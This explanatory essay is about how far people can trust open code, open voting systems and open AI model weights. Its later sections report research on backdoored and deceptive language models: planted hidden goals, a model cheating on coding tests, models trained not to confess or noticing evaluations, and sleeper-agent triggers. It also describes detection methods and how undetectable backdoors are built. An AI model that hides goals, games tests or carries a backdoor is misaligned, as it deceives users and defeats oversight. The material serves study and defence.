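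Attackers have tried similar tricks on real projects. In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's source code and added two lines containing `uid = 0`, where a reader would expect `uid == 0`. The single equals sign made the user the administrator instead of checking whether they were. The kernel's developers caught the change before release because it had no matching record in the main repository. That check tested the correspondence between the copy and the main repository, and it might not have helped if the attacker had been a trusted contributor, as in the XZ case.

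Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would stop such a contributor. In 2020, they used false names to send Linux maintainers small patches that each fixed a minor bug but would have introduced a vulnerability. They reported that some of these patches won approval, and said they had warned the maintainers before any patch entered the kernel. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later concluded instead that kernel developers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch. The test included too few patches to settle how often reviewers catch such attempts.

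The maintainers had not agreed to the experiment, and many were furious. In April 2021, a leading kernel developer barred the university from contributing, and volunteers spent weeks rechecking hundreds of its earlier patches. The researchers withdrew their paper. Because maintainers have so little time, it is difficult to repeat this kind of study ethically without their consent, and maintainers who had consented would be more alert than usual.

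Having many readers helps less against deliberate faults than against accidental ones. Readers can spot some kinds of accidental fault, so a large crowd finds a good share of them on average. Someone who plants a fault can choose a kind that readers usually miss. In the example with a shared blind spot, 1,000 readers would find about half of the accidental faults and none of the deliberate ones. The attacker's main difficulty is that the code stays public, so the fault must also get past later readers, who may know more or have better tools.

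### Audits, fuzzing and research

Permission to read the code also lets a few experts choose what to examine without waiting for an invitation. Mehta found Heartbleed this way, and so did the cryptographers who found the faults in Swiss Post's voting system. By the earlier calculation, one expert with a 50% chance of spotting a fault is about as likely to find it as a group of 34 independent readers with a 2% chance each.

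Access to the source helps these experts find vulnerabilities. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner searched nine versions of the same web application for vulnerabilities, both by reading the source code and by running an automated black-box tool. Reading the code was more effective, but the tool was a useful complement.

Open code is also easy to fuzz. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and checks for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further, so they gradually reach deeper parts of the program. In 2015, Hanno Böck, whose Fuzzing Project had funding from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, showed that a free fuzzer could find Heartbleed within hours. Since late 2016, Google has run fuzzers continuously on important open-source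 projects at no charge.

By 2022, the fuzzer syzkaller had found more than 3,000 Linux kernel bugs that developers then fixed. But Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no effect on how long the kernel's memory-related vulnerabilities lasted, even though fuzzers are best at finding these faults. One reason may be that developers fix many of the bugs before anyone lists them as vulnerabilities. Another may be that fuzzing has to continue indefinitely because earlier rounds miss bugs. Researchers found two of the longest-lived vulnerabilities in the data, each about 13 years old, when they fuzzed the kernel's USB code again, two years after an earlier round.

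Fuzzers are of little use against a well-made backdoor. Suppose a program accepts a secret eight-byte password and stores only its hash, so a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible passwords, and a fuzzer trying a million a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Even if it hit the right one, the program would log it in without crashing, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss the backdoor.

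### Open and closed software compared

None of this shows that closed software is safer. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code*, an opinion piece by a supporter of open source, accepts that open code often goes unread but argues that closed code has even fewer potential readers, and that hierarchy and groupthink make their reviews worse. That is plausible, although a company can pay specialists to read code that no volunteer would choose to read. A project can have both public code and paid specialists. Chromium is open source, Google pays many of its developers, and its vulnerabilities had the shortest average lifetime of the 11 projects.

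Faults can go unnoticed in closed software for a long time. In 2020, Microsoft fixed a critical, 17-year-old vulnerability in Windows' DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. But nobody outside Microsoft can calculate how long vulnerabilities last on average in Windows, as researchers did for Linux, because the history of its source code is secret. Vendors can also fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, so a short public list may mean that the code is good or only that the vendor disclosed little.

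Direct comparisons have to rely on these incomplete lists. In 2009, Guido Schryen compared the published vulnerabilities of eight open-source and nine closed packages and found no significant difference in severity. In half of the comparisons, new vulnerabilities were published more often for the open packages, and in the rest there was no difference. The open packages might have had more faults to begin with, or more people might have been finding them.

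## What people who cannot read code must still trust

Most people who depend on a program cannot read code, so publishing its source code helps them only if they can rely on the people who do read it. In 2009, Germany's constitutional court decided that voters should not have to rely on experts in this way.

### The German voting-machine judgment

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines counted the votes and stored them only in electronic memory. A federal institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets. Two citizens challenged the election, arguing among other things that the authorities should have published the reports and the source code.

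The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that publication would not have been enough, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special expert knowledge. The judges reasoned that voters transfer power to parliament by electing it, so they need well-founded confidence that the result reflects their votes. In a republic, the judges said, checking this is a task for the citizens themselves.

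A message on the machine's screen confirming the vote did not meet this standard, because voters would still be relying on the machine. A printout of the totals did not meet it either, because it shows only that the machine counted as many votes as there were voters. The judges were also concerned that one fault in a program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying a paper election takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

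The judges thought that publishing source code would make no "major contribution" to the checking that the constitution requires, because only interested specialists can evaluate the code, and they do so long before anyone votes. They thought official testing could not make up for the lack of public checking either, but a paper record could if the machine printed each vote for the voter to inspect and officials kept the paper for a recount. The court did not annul the election, because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them.

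The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, welcomed the end of a "culture of expertism". It called the ruling a de facto ban because voting machines save no money once a single voter can demand a paper recount. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*, the 2005 Bundestag election was the last in which local authorities could use the machines.

Open code could not have satisfied the court by itself. If Nedap had published its source code and every specialist in Germany had approved it, an untrained voter would still have had to trust the specialists, or an AI reviewer if the voter had asked one. Even a programmer in the polling station could not have seen whether the machine was running the published code. The machines displayed checksums, which are similar to hashes, but as one of the complainants pointed out, the installed software calculated these itself,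 so an altered program could have displayed the expected values.

Systems like Swiss Post's are harder to judge by the court's standard, because they produce mathematical proofs that anyone can check with a suitable program. The court left open whether technical means other than paper might be acceptable. But a voter who runs a checking program must trust whoever wrote it and the cryptographers who say that a valid proof means a correct count. A valid proof did not guarantee a correct count in Swiss Post's 2019 system. Read strictly, the court's standard probably excludes such systems too.

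Paper elections remove the need to trust experts, although voters still depend on one another. Nobody can watch every polling station, so each voter trusts thousands of strangers to observe the count elsewhere. Those strangers need no special skill, and any voter could have taken the place of one of them.

### Checking the result instead of the software

The paper record that the court had in mind is an example of what the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and his colleague John Wack called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if faulty or altered software cannot undetectably change the outcome of an election. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all of the system's software. If the attacker could then rig the election without risk of discovery, the system depends on its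 software.

Most American voters already used a software-independent system in 2006. The voter marks a paper ballot and feeds it into a scanner, which records and counts the vote. After the election, officials can draw a random sample of ballots and compare them by hand with the scanner's records. If the scanner misread 1% of the ballots, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

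1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>,

or about 95%. Nobody has to read the scanner's code for this, and observers need only be able to read a ballot. If the sample reveals a problem, officials can count all the paper by hand. Rivest calls a system strongly software independent if, as here, officials can correct the result without holding the election again.

His advice is to "verify the election results, not the voting system". He argues that finding every error in a large program is practically impossible, so a result that depends on the program being correct will always be somewhat suspect. If officials insist on certifying such a system, he would require published source code, a formal proof that the program is correct and proof that the machine is running that program.

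Even with software independence, voters must trust someone to guard the ballots until the recount. Some machines print the ballot for the voter, and Rivest's definition assumes that enough voters will look at the printout, though he accepts that some never will. A voter who notices a wrong name may still be unable to prove that the machine made the mistake.

Few products let people check the software without examining its code. An employee can recalculate a payslip without seeing the payroll software, and engineers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust. Both checks work because people can compare the software's output with an independent record or measurement. Users can't check a messaging app's promise of secrecy this way, because a message arrives in the same form whether or not the app has also sent a copy to someone else. Those who care about that promise have to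 rely on people who can examine the app.

### Why relying on experts can be rational

Suppose a journalist who can't read code wants to exchange messages with a confidential source through an encrypted messaging app. The app scrambles each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company behind the app says that even its own staff can't read the messages, and it has published the source code.

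In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that someone who cannot assess the evidence can still have a rational belief. A journalist who cannot read code may have good reasons to believe that a certain cryptographer has good reasons to believe that an app is secure, even if the journalist would not understand the cryptographer's reasons. Thinking everything through for oneself leads in practice to cruder and less reliable beliefs. A journalist who trusted their own impression after a weekend with the source code would be less rational than one who asked the cryptographer.

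Experts also depend on other experts. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Similarly, a cryptographer who reviews the messenger may trust other people's work on the phone's operating system or the mathematics of the cipher.

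Hardwig requires that a chain of people relying on one another end with someone who has the evidence. This matters for open code because the journalist may trust a technology columnist, who trusts a security forum, whose members assume that somebody has read the code. If nobody has, no one in the chain has good reason to trust it, even though each person relied on someone who seemed better informed.

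### How a layperson can choose between experts

Hardwig offers less help when experts disagree, such as when one researcher says the messenger is safe and another says it leaks messages. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by experts, signs of bias, and track records.

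The journalist cannot judge most of the technical arguments but can see which points each side answers. If the critic answers every point the defender makes, and the defender never addresses the critic's main point, that is some evidence that the critic knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, polished reply is much weaker evidence, because people can learn to debate well without knowing the subject.

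Agreement among experts is easy to misread because many endorsements can rest on a single audit. Suppose an auditor would approve a secure messenger 90% of the time and an insecure one 30% of the time. Approval is then three times as likely if the app is secure. A journalist who was 50% confident that the app was secure should be 75% confident after the auditor approves it. Fifty articles repeating the auditor's conclusion should not change that confidence, because they would have appeared whether or not the auditor was right. Approval from a second auditor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first auditor's, would raise it to 90%.

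Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert may read the first's report but must test its reasoning. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, likewise defends judging for oneself as an appropriate ideal for experts, even if laypeople should often defer.

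Bias is one of the easier things for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. The journalist can ask who paid for each review of the messenger, but a bias shared by a whole profession would be much harder to notice.

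Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide. A layperson can't calculate when the next eclipse will occur but can see whether an astronomer's prediction comes true. Similarly, a researcher may report a vulnerability that a journalist could never have found. If the vendor confirms it, fixes it and credits the researcher, the journalist can tell that the researcher was right.

Such a record is a better guide to a reviewer's warnings than to their reassurances. If a researcher wrongly declares a messaging app free of backdoors, nobody may ever find out. So the journalist could see an excellent list of confirmed discoveries and still not know how often that researcher misses something.

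### From a chosen auditor to an open set of checkers

Hardwig's case for relying on experts is weaker when a vendor hires an auditor and keeps the code secret. He says that bias matters less among experts than between an expert and a layperson, because biased experts "will be found out" when their peers test their arguments. Most of an auditor's peers cannot do this unless the vendor publishes the code.

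If users rely on a single auditor, a vendor who wants to hide a backdoor has to deceive or corrupt only that auditor. If the code is public, the vendor has to deceive or corrupt everyone who might find the backdoor, including people it has never heard of. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who examines the code has a 10% chance of failing to report the backdoor, through carelessness or dishonesty. The chance that it goes unreported is then 10% with one auditor, but 0.1% with three people who examine the code independently.

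Anyone can comment on open code, so some people will praise it without having read it. Fake accounts are also easy to create, as the pressure on XZ Utils' maintainer showed. The journalist should therefore give little weight to the number of endorsements. A report of a fault deserves more weight, because its author can publish the reasons and a test that others can repeat. For example, someone might report that the messenger sends a copy of every encryption key to a certain server, and list the steps for observing this. A computing student who couldn't have found the fault might still be able to repeat those steps.

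The checkers do not all have to be impartial to protect the user, because they are unlikely to share a reason for staying silent about a backdoor. A rival company could win customers by exposing one, and an academic could build a reputation. A foreign intelligence service might look too, though it could prefer to exploit the backdoor quietly.

The journalist is still trusting experts. Hardwig says that a layperson who checks one expert by asking others has "only extended and refined this reliance". But open inspection lets the journalist rely on a weaker assumption. The journalist has to believe that at least one of the people who looked is honest and competent, and that the journalist would hear about what they found, rather than that one chosen auditor is honest and competent.

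That assumption is easier to satisfy only if someone actually inspected the product. An auditor has agreed to do so and may lose clients or be sued for doing it badly, whereas people who are merely free to inspect it have made no such commitment. A published report by a named auditor, on code that others can also examine, combines some of the advantages of both approaches.

The German court would still reject this arrangement for elections. It could be strict because voters could already check paper ballots themselves. The same standard would rule out every encrypted messenger, open-source or closed-source, because nobody has devised one whose secrecy an untrained person can check.

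### What it means that nobody has found anything

Usually, the journalist will have no dispute between experts to judge. The code has been public for years, and nobody has reported a backdoor. How strongly this suggests that there is no backdoor depends on how likely it is that someone would have found and reported one.

*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on five conditions that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out for such reasoning. For the messenger, these are that someone is checking the code, that this person would reliably find and report a backdoor, that enough time has passed, that no report has appeared, and that the journalist would have come across a report if there were one. The time condition is hard to meet for apps that change often. The XZ backdoor went unreported for five weeks, so the lack of reports about an update released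 yesterday is very weak evidence that it is safe.

Bayes' rule shows how much silence should count. Let *b* be the probability of a backdoor before considering the silence, and *d* the probability that public review would have exposed it by now. Assuming that nobody raises a false alarm about a clean program, the probability of a backdoor given the silence is

*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)].

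Suppose the journalist starts with a 10% suspicion. If 100 independent readers with a 2% chance each have examined the code, *d* is about 0.867, and the result is

(0.1 × 0.133) / (0.1 × 0.133 + 0.9) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5%. If review would have caught the backdoor only 10% of the time, as with about five such readers, the suspicion barely changes:

| Chance that review would have exposed a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after silence |
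|---|---|
| 87% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

The last row applies if the attacker chose a kind of backdoor that none of the readers would recognise. More years without a report from the same readers would then provide no further evidence of safety.

People often overestimate *d* because they consider only whether somebody would have found the backdoor and forget that the journalist must also hear about it. If readers would have found the backdoor 87% of the time, but the journalist would have heard about only half of those discoveries, *d* falls to about 43% and the remaining suspicion is about 6%.

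A person's initial suspicion also matters. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a government forced the company to add a backdoor should still put it at about 12% after the better review. People who start with very different suspicions may therefore reasonably disagree about whether to use the app, even though they all know that no one has reported a backdoor.

However, silence cannot reasonably make anyone more suspicious. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* criticises Earl Warren, a Californian politician, for treating the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans during the Second World War as a sign that a secret group of saboteurs existed. But sabotage would have been evidence for such a group, so its absence had to be evidence against one, even if only weakly. It would be the same mistake to argue that the messenger's backdoor must be very well hidden because nobody has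 found it.

The hardest part for the journalist is estimating *d*, which takes some of the expertise the journalist lacks. Published audits and past discoveries of faults help. A messaging app in which outsiders have reported a dozen faults, all since fixed, may deserve more confidence than one with no reported faults, because its history shows that people examine the code and publish what they find. But if all twelve faults were accidents, they are much weaker evidence that the same people would catch a backdoor.

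## What inspecting a model's weights can reveal

Nobody can read a large model's weights the way a skilled programmer can read a messaging app's source code. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. Looking at each one for a second would take more than 2,200 years and still wouldn't reveal whether the model had a backdoor.

### Why nobody can read weights like code

A line of code usually does one job. But Llama 3.3's weights are unlabelled, and the model uses almost all of them for every token it processes, so a reviewer has no particular place to look for a behaviour.

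As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, with 8,192 per token in Llama 3.3. The model handles far more concepts than that, so it can't reserve one number for each. Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three topics. It might represent law as (1, 0), medicine as (−0.5, 0.87) and sport as (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions 120 degrees apart. Someone who sees only that the first number is −0.5 can't tell medicine from sport. Each topic is a direction that involves the whole list, and researchers have to find that direction before they can interpret the numbers.

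Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which gives those scanners no code to recognise. Researchers have therefore developed other methods:

| Method | What the inspector needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Permission to send prompts | Behaviour that no test prompt sets off |
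| Probes on activations | The weights, and example prompts related to the behaviour | Behaviour unlike the examples |
| Splitting activations into features | The weights, and a large sample of text | Behaviour that the sample text never sets off |
| Comparison with an earlier version | The weights of both versions | Anything already in the earlier version |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights | Backdoors that leave no recoverable traces of their trigger |

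### Auditing exercises with planted behaviours

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit such biases and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

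*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth had neither the weights nor the training data and could only send prompts. The successful teams also searched the training data, so the exercise can't show how much the weights helped. People who download an open-weight model usually don't get the training data.

*AuditBench* is a better test of the weights alone. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

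| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus unformatted texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus opening words forced on the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts and did not examine the weights. Tools that examined activations helped only with the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned about their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

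Having the weights can still help an inspector who uses only the best tools. Companies that serve closed models often don't let customers write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, but anyone who runs the weights can do both. One model with a planted behaviour gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

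A human expert might have used the internal evidence better than this investigator did. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The tools detected activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. On the other hand, behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training.

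### Probes and features

A probe is a simple calculation that looks for one kind of behaviour in a model's activations. To build one, a researcher averages the activations for prompts that involve the behaviour, averages those for prompts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), the difference is *w* = (0.8, −0.2). The probe then multiplies each new list of activations *h* by *w*, number by number, and adds the results:

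score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂.

A prompt with activations (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.50, while one with (0.2, 0.5) scores 0.06. In a real model, the sum has thousands of terms.

Anthropic researchers tried probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probes ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers built some of the probes from generic sentence pairs that gave no information about the trigger.

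But a probe of this kind responds only when the trigger is in the prompt, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could run it on a million ordinary prompts and see nothing unusual. It is more useful for monitoring the model while people are using it. Similar probes also work less well on some other backdoors. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested them on a model whose backdoor came from poisoned human feedback. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but couldn't fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

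Sparse autoencoders are a more ambitious tool. They learn a large collection of directions, called features, and describe each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …,

where each *v* is a feature, each *f* is how active it is, and most of the *f*s are zero. In the example with three topics, the activations (0.5, 0.87) are the sum of law and medicine, so the text is probably about both.

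*LLM Forensics* (2026) used these features to study models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so removing the most obvious one might have left the backdoor working. Removing certain others did suppress it.

The researchers knew the triggers, which an ordinary inspector would not. An autoencoder also learns its features from sample text, and if that text never contains the trigger, nothing in the training would lead it to learn a feature for the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a test in which an autoencoder's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 when half of the examples contained the concept that researchers were looking for, but 0.24 when only 1% did.

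In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully, because this had proved difficult. The team would instead concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It had made more progress on translating models' internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey said they were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic's team has the weights, the training data and many specialists, so outsiders with only the weights should not expect to do better.

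### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Institute's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how model audits and monitoring could become less effective.

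A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. But an auditor who sees only good behaviour can't tell how much of it would continue outside the test.

White-box access can help show whether a model behaves better because it recognizes that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as influential. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations that were related to being tested, suppressed them and repeated the tests. In some cases the model then behaved worse, which suggests that its awareness of the test had improved the earlier results.

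Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to make it more honest by changing its activations, which customers of a closed model can't do. But when Sheshadri and colleagues did this, the models often reported faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time.

### Comparing a model with a clean version

Many open-weight models are fine-tuned copies of other models. An inspector who has both the original and the copy can subtract the original's weights from the copy's and examine only what changed.

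WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's method, uses singular value decomposition to split this difference into directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. In every layer, it takes the top 20 directions from each of two groups of weights. It records how closely the activations line up with these directions during normal use, and flags any prompt that falls outside the usual range.

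Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch in nine set-ups with backdoored language models. It flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. False alarms also become rarer with use, because the *n*th harmless prompt has about a 2/*n* chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*.

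Like a probe, WeightWatch flags a trigger when someone uses it but does not identify the trigger in advance. It also depends on the earlier version being clean, because a backdoor that the original developer put in both versions does not show up in the difference between their weights. The method therefore protects users from whoever did the fine-tuning, but not from the developer of the base model.

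Comparing a model's weights with those of the original can reveal changes that behavioural tests miss. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), a study of 18 models published in November, describes an altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-2 in which about 5,600 of the 2.8 billion weights (0.0002%) had changed. On eight ordinary prompts, the copy and the original always had the same most likely next token. But when Tanveer compared their weights, the most altered row stood out by 226 standard deviations, well above the threshold of 3 for flagging a row.

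The check also flagged a harmless model. Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model by the same method, one on poisoned examples and one on harmless ones. Their highest scores were 14.6 and 14.1, so the check showed that someone had changed both models but not which change was malicious.

### Searching without a clean version

An inspector who distrusts the original developer has no clean version to compare. Microsoft built a scanner for this situation that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works roughly as follows:

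1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, and lets it continue. A poisoned model tends to reproduce parts of the examples that poisoned it.
2. The scanner collects phrases that stand out in these outputs.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and measures two things: whether the model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and whether its output becomes unusually predictable.
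4. It ranks the phrases by how much they behave like triggers.

Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures how unpredictable the next token is, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger makes one of them 99% likely, the entropy falls below 0.1 bits.

A program with a secret password accepts only that exact password, but Microsoft found that part of a model's trigger often works too, and in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could set off planted backdoors. This makes the scanner's search easier. Suppose a trigger has five tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000. There are 10²⁵ possible combinations, but if any one of the five tokens works alone, trying each token in the vocabulary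 once will find it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. On six models that had learned to write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

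Other researchers have found poisoned models that leak little. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own. Tanveer ran a similar leak test on two models. The one with poisoned training data reproduced the planted reply in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The other, whose weights had been edited directly, reproduced neither. Direct editing may leave no poisoned examples for a model to memorise, and a dishonest developer could use it.

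Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that the inspector assumes is clean, which need not be the suspect model's base version. They train the public model to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The inspector then runs thousands of other prompts through both models and reads the prompts on which their activations differ most.

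One of their test models responded to obsessive declarations of love for Harry Potter by quoting the villain, Voldemort. The method gave high scores to related prompts as well as exact triggers, so an inspector could notice the theme without guessing the trigger. Its ranking of prompt groups scored 0.78, where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. On a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain them. That expectation seems reasonable for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so when the trigger is an obscure code.

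WeightWatch can also run on a model's weights alone. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried this, it detected every trigger in some models and did little better than chance in others.

Tanveer also tested a scanner without clean versions, on 22 models:

| Model | Called backdoored | Called suspicious | Called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Nobody could use this scanner to approve a model, because a user who rejected every model it found suspicious would have rejected all 22. Its strongest verdict was correct every time, but Tanveer had adjusted its rules using some of the same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

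Even an accurate scanner would mostly raise false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about ten clean ones and, on average, 0.88 backdoored ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. A scanner that supplies a working trigger avoids much of this problem, because other people can test the trigger.

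### What outsiders have found in released models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The office later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

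In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported on an experiment in which it gave DeepSeek-R1 the same programming tasks with and without politically sensitive details. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt contained no such details, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused to write the code in 45% of the tasks that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer.

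CrowdStrike thought this pattern was more likely to be an accident than a backdoor, although it looks like one. Developers in China have to train models to follow official positions, and this may have taught the model to associate certain topics with negative behaviour in general. The experiment could not show whether the developer intended the pattern.

None of these results required anyone to examine the weights. But downloading them let CrowdStrike run the model itself and rule out filters on DeepSeek's servers as the cause.

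Examining weights has produced more modest findings. Zhong and Raghunathan compared released versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama with their base models. They found that fine-tuning had emphasised, among other things, mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Because OLMo is fully open, they could check their findings about it against its published fine-tuning data. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on censorship in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. It scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how they measured differences in activations, compared with 0.16 for a random order. People already knew about this kind of censorship from asking models questions.

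None of these studies found a deliberate backdoor in a major developer's model. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because the available methods often miss planted backdoors.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better methods might close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors will escape any practical test, if standard assumptions in cryptography are true. Suppose a test *D* examines a model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". A backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *D* that runs in a feasible amount of time,

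|Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(clean model) = 1]|

is negligibly small. No such test can then do noticeably better than guessing.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be given a backdoor that inspectors can't detect by sending inputs alone. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The backdoored model changes its answer only when an input carries a hidden signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. An inspector could send inputs for years without finding one where the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

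Their stronger result applies even to inspectors who have all the weights and the training data, but they proved it only for two simple kinds of network. One of these, called random Fourier features, turns an input *x* into a list of cosines,

cos(2π(*Gx* + *b*)),

and classifies the input by whether a weighted sum of the cosines is positive. The developer picks *G* and *b* at random, and training sets only the weights in the sum. A dishonest developer can choose a *G* that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding a matching secret change to an input shifts almost every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, the cosines change sign and the classification flips.

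An inspector could distinguish this *G* from an honest one only by solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no computer can solve such problems in a reasonable time, and newer encryption standards rely on similar assumptions. The other network has a single hidden layer, and the proof for it assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data.

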